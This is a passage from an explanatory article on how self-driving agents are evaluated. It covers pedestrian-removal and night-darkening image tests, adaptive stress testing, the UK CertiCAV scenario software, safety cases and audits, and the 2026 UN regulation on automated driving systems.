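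1. They selected recorded scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, including 246 from NAVSIM's Singapore recordings.
2. They made two altered copies of each scene. In one, software cut out the pedestrian and filled the gap with background. In the other, it darkened and tinted the image to resemble night.
3. A separate object detector checked the edits. It found the pedestrian in all the originals, 89.9% of the darkened images and 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed.
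4. Each agent planned a path for all three versions with the same speed reading.
5. The researchers compared the first 2.5 seconds of the paths.

The distance between two paths X and Y is the average over the time steps t in the set T:

D(X, Y) = (1/|T|) Σₜ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

Let F be the distance between the original path and the path without the pedestrian, and I the distance between the original path and the path when the scene is darkened to look like night. An agent that responds to the pedestrian and ignores the lighting has a large F and a small I. A large F doesn't by itself show avoidance, because the path can also move towards the pedestrian. The researchers counted a response as avoidance only if F was at least 0.5 metres and the average clearance to the pedestrian grew by at least 0.5 metres. Where they had a darkened version, F also had to exceed I.

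The recorded car was stationary in most scenes, so the researchers also gave the agents speed readings of 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian went. The agents avoided the pedestrian in 15 of these cases, or 1.9%. The standard was undemanding, since braking at about 0.5 m/s² shifts a path by an average of 0.5 metres over 2.5 seconds.

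The test also helped explain why some agents' planned paths hit the pedestrian more often than others'. DiffusionDrive's path rarely reached the pedestrian, mainly because it planned to drive only half as far as the human driver. SimLingo, whose paths hit the pedestrian most often, planned to drive more than twice as far as the human driver. Its path moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13, though it had trained in a simulator and real images were new to it. In another test on nuScenes images, darkening the picture moved every agent's path at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did.

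The 1.9% figure is not an accident rate, because each agent planned only once and gets no credit if it would have braked a second later. An agent that sees several past frames also gets contradictory inputs, because the frames come from a stationary car while the speed reading is 8 m/s. The results are still worrying, and obtaining them required only the agents' planned paths.

An evaluator also has to decide how the path *should* change. Software testers call such an expectation a metamorphic relation. It lets them check two outputs against each other without knowing the correct output for either. For example, adding a pedestrian in front of the car should never make it plan to go faster. *AutoMT* (2025) generates these relations from traffic rules, and three experts judged whether they matched the rules. The right change is less clear for weather and lighting. *SparseWAM* (2026) uses 400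 pairs of images for each of four edits: removing the car ahead, inserting a pedestrian, changing the scene to night and adding heavy rain. A careful driver may slow down in heavy rain, so a changed path isn't necessarily a fault. Three of the agents in *Beyond the Leaderboard* planned to go 12% to 37% faster in the dark, which is much harder to defend.

These tests find only dependencies that somebody thought to look for. An agent may fail only when two particular cues coincide, and 20 possible cues give 190 pairs and about a million combinations. The edits can also leave traces that affect the agent's path. When the researchers pasted filled-in patches onto empty road, the paths moved 5% to 17% as much as when they removed a pedestrian.

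### Searching for failures

Evaluators can also have an algorithm look for dangerous situations. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. At each time step t, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a pedestrian's change of speed or an error in a sensor reading, and the simulator moves the agent's car. A common way to score a sequence is

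R = Σₜ log p(xₜ) − c

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance in the traffic model, and c is zero if the run ends in a failure and a large penalty otherwise. The penalty is smaller if the car only just missed the pedestrian, which guides the search towards a collision. After each run, the search favours choices that led to higher scores. It needs only the resulting motion, so it works on a sealed agent.

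Suppose one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 1% each, perhaps a pedestrian zigzagging into the car, while another requires a single disturbance with a probability of 5%, perhaps a pedestrian hesitating once. The first contributes 3 · ln 0.01 = −13.8 to the score and the second contributes ln 0.05 = −3.0, so the search ranks the second crash higher.

A search that finds a crash proves that the agent can crash, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none proves much less. If an evaluator draws 10,000 situations at random from a traffic model and the agent fails in none, the rule of three puts its failure rate in similar traffic below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply when a search selects the situations. All its runs may have tested one kind of near-miss, or it may be unable to produce the disturbance that would make the agent fail.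 For example, a search that can move pedestrians but not remove cars can't reveal what agent B depends on.

An evaluator can measure how well a search detects faults by planting some, for example by delaying an agent's brake commands in certain situations, and counting how many the search finds. If the same search finds no faults in the original agent, that result means little when the search missed 8 of 20 planted faults and is more convincing when it found all 20, but only for faults similar to the planted ones.

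### Scenario-based assessment: CertiCAV

An official assessment also needs scenarios that others can repeat. The UK's CertiCAV project, which Connected Places Catapult led for the Department for Transport, built open-source software for this. Connected Places Catapult's *Implementing and evaluating safety metrics for CAVs* describes how the software downloads scenarios from a database, runs them in a driving simulator and evaluates the results. The software is a proof of concept, and the project describes its report as a "thought-piece", not official recommendations.

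CertiCAV first had to turn general expectations into measurable requirements. For example, the UK's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. A program that checks this needs rules for when overtaking begins, which points on the car and the bicycle to measure between, and how to treat an agent that never overtakes. An agent that stays behind the cyclist for the whole run doesn't break the distance rule, but it hasn't shown that it can overtake safely. Zeyn Saigol, the project's technical lead, concluded that collisions and time to collision are not enough by themselves, and that implementing metrics gives a deep understanding of such issues.

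Scenarios are also hard to repeat when agents drive differently. Suppose another car is scripted to cut in after ten seconds, 15 metres ahead of where a test car travelling at 50 km/h would be. An agent that drives at 40 km/h will be about 28 metres farther back by then, so the gap will be about 43 metres and the test will be easy. The assessor can trigger the manoeuvre by distance instead, but the agents will still meet it at different speeds.

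The number of variations grows quickly too. A scenario with five adjustable quantities and ten values for each has 100,000 versions. At 30 seconds each, they take 833 hours of simulated driving and cover only one type of scenario.

### Safety cases, audits and monitoring

Assessors therefore ask for more than test results. The main document is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It is meant to explain why the tests support a conclusion about driving that nobody has tested.

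Topan and colleagues give the example of a developer who claims in a safety case that a car turning or crossing at unprotected junctions gets into at most one serious conflict in 20,000 hours of operation. Supporting this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. Because the claim concerns only junctions, the developer can extract the junctions from recordings of that driving and rerun them in simulation. The developer then has to explain why the recordings represent customers' journeys, why the simulator is realistic enough and how labelling errors affect the result.

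An assessor can challenge each of these steps. For example, they might ask how the developer knows that the car responds to approaching traffic and not to something else in the recordings. A good answer would include tests that move or remove the approaching car. The safety case requires the developer to explain why the tests would have caught the problem of agent B, though it doesn't solve that problem.

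Auditors also examine the developer's safety management, which covers how the company identifies hazards, approves software changes and decides on a release. NVIDIA reports that TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, assessed the safety management planning and testing strategy for its driverless system. This assessment is useful evidence about how NVIDIA plans to work, but it doesn't establish that the car drives safely.

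Monitoring in service checks the argument after release. Topan and colleagues recommend comparing failure rates in customers' cars with those measured before release, and checking whether customers drive where the developer expected. For example, if every red light in the tests had a car already waiting at it, service records could show that customers' cars are often the first to stop. Monitoring can find such a gap only after people have been exposed to it, and very rare failures may take years to appear.

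Developers write their own safety cases and choose much of the evidence, so a persuasive document can make weak tests look better than they are. Waymo says it deploys an improved version of its software only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". Outsiders can't check that judgement from crash statistics, because a new version has not yet driven many miles.

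### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted common rules for automated driving systems. It issued them as a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can use as a basis for their own rules. Both cover systems that do all the driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they do not cover simpler driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

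Neither instrument relies on a fixed list of tests. The manufacturer has to show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a standard close to the wording of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the other main requirements:

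- an audited safety management system that covers the system's whole life
- test environments, including simulators, that meet criteria for credibility
- continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road
- a device that records safety-relevant data.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft Global Technical Regulation lets authorities require demonstrations, audits or further tests rather than rely on the manufacturer's tests alone. How strict the rules are in practice will depend partly on whether authorities have the staff and expertise to question a simulator's results.

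The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day. That can't happen before the end of January 2027, although UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

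None of these requirements depends on whether the system is modular or end-to-end. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) calls the rules "strictly technology-neutral". CLEPA represents car suppliers and helped draft the rules, but the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) and Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describe them in similar terms.

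Neutral rules may still be easier to satisfy with some designs than with others. The developer of a modular system can support a claim about pedestrians with separate tests of detection, prediction and braking, while the developer of a single network may have only driving results and tests with altered inputs. If an authority required every developer to report a detection rate, it would in effect require every agent to have a part that detects pedestrians.
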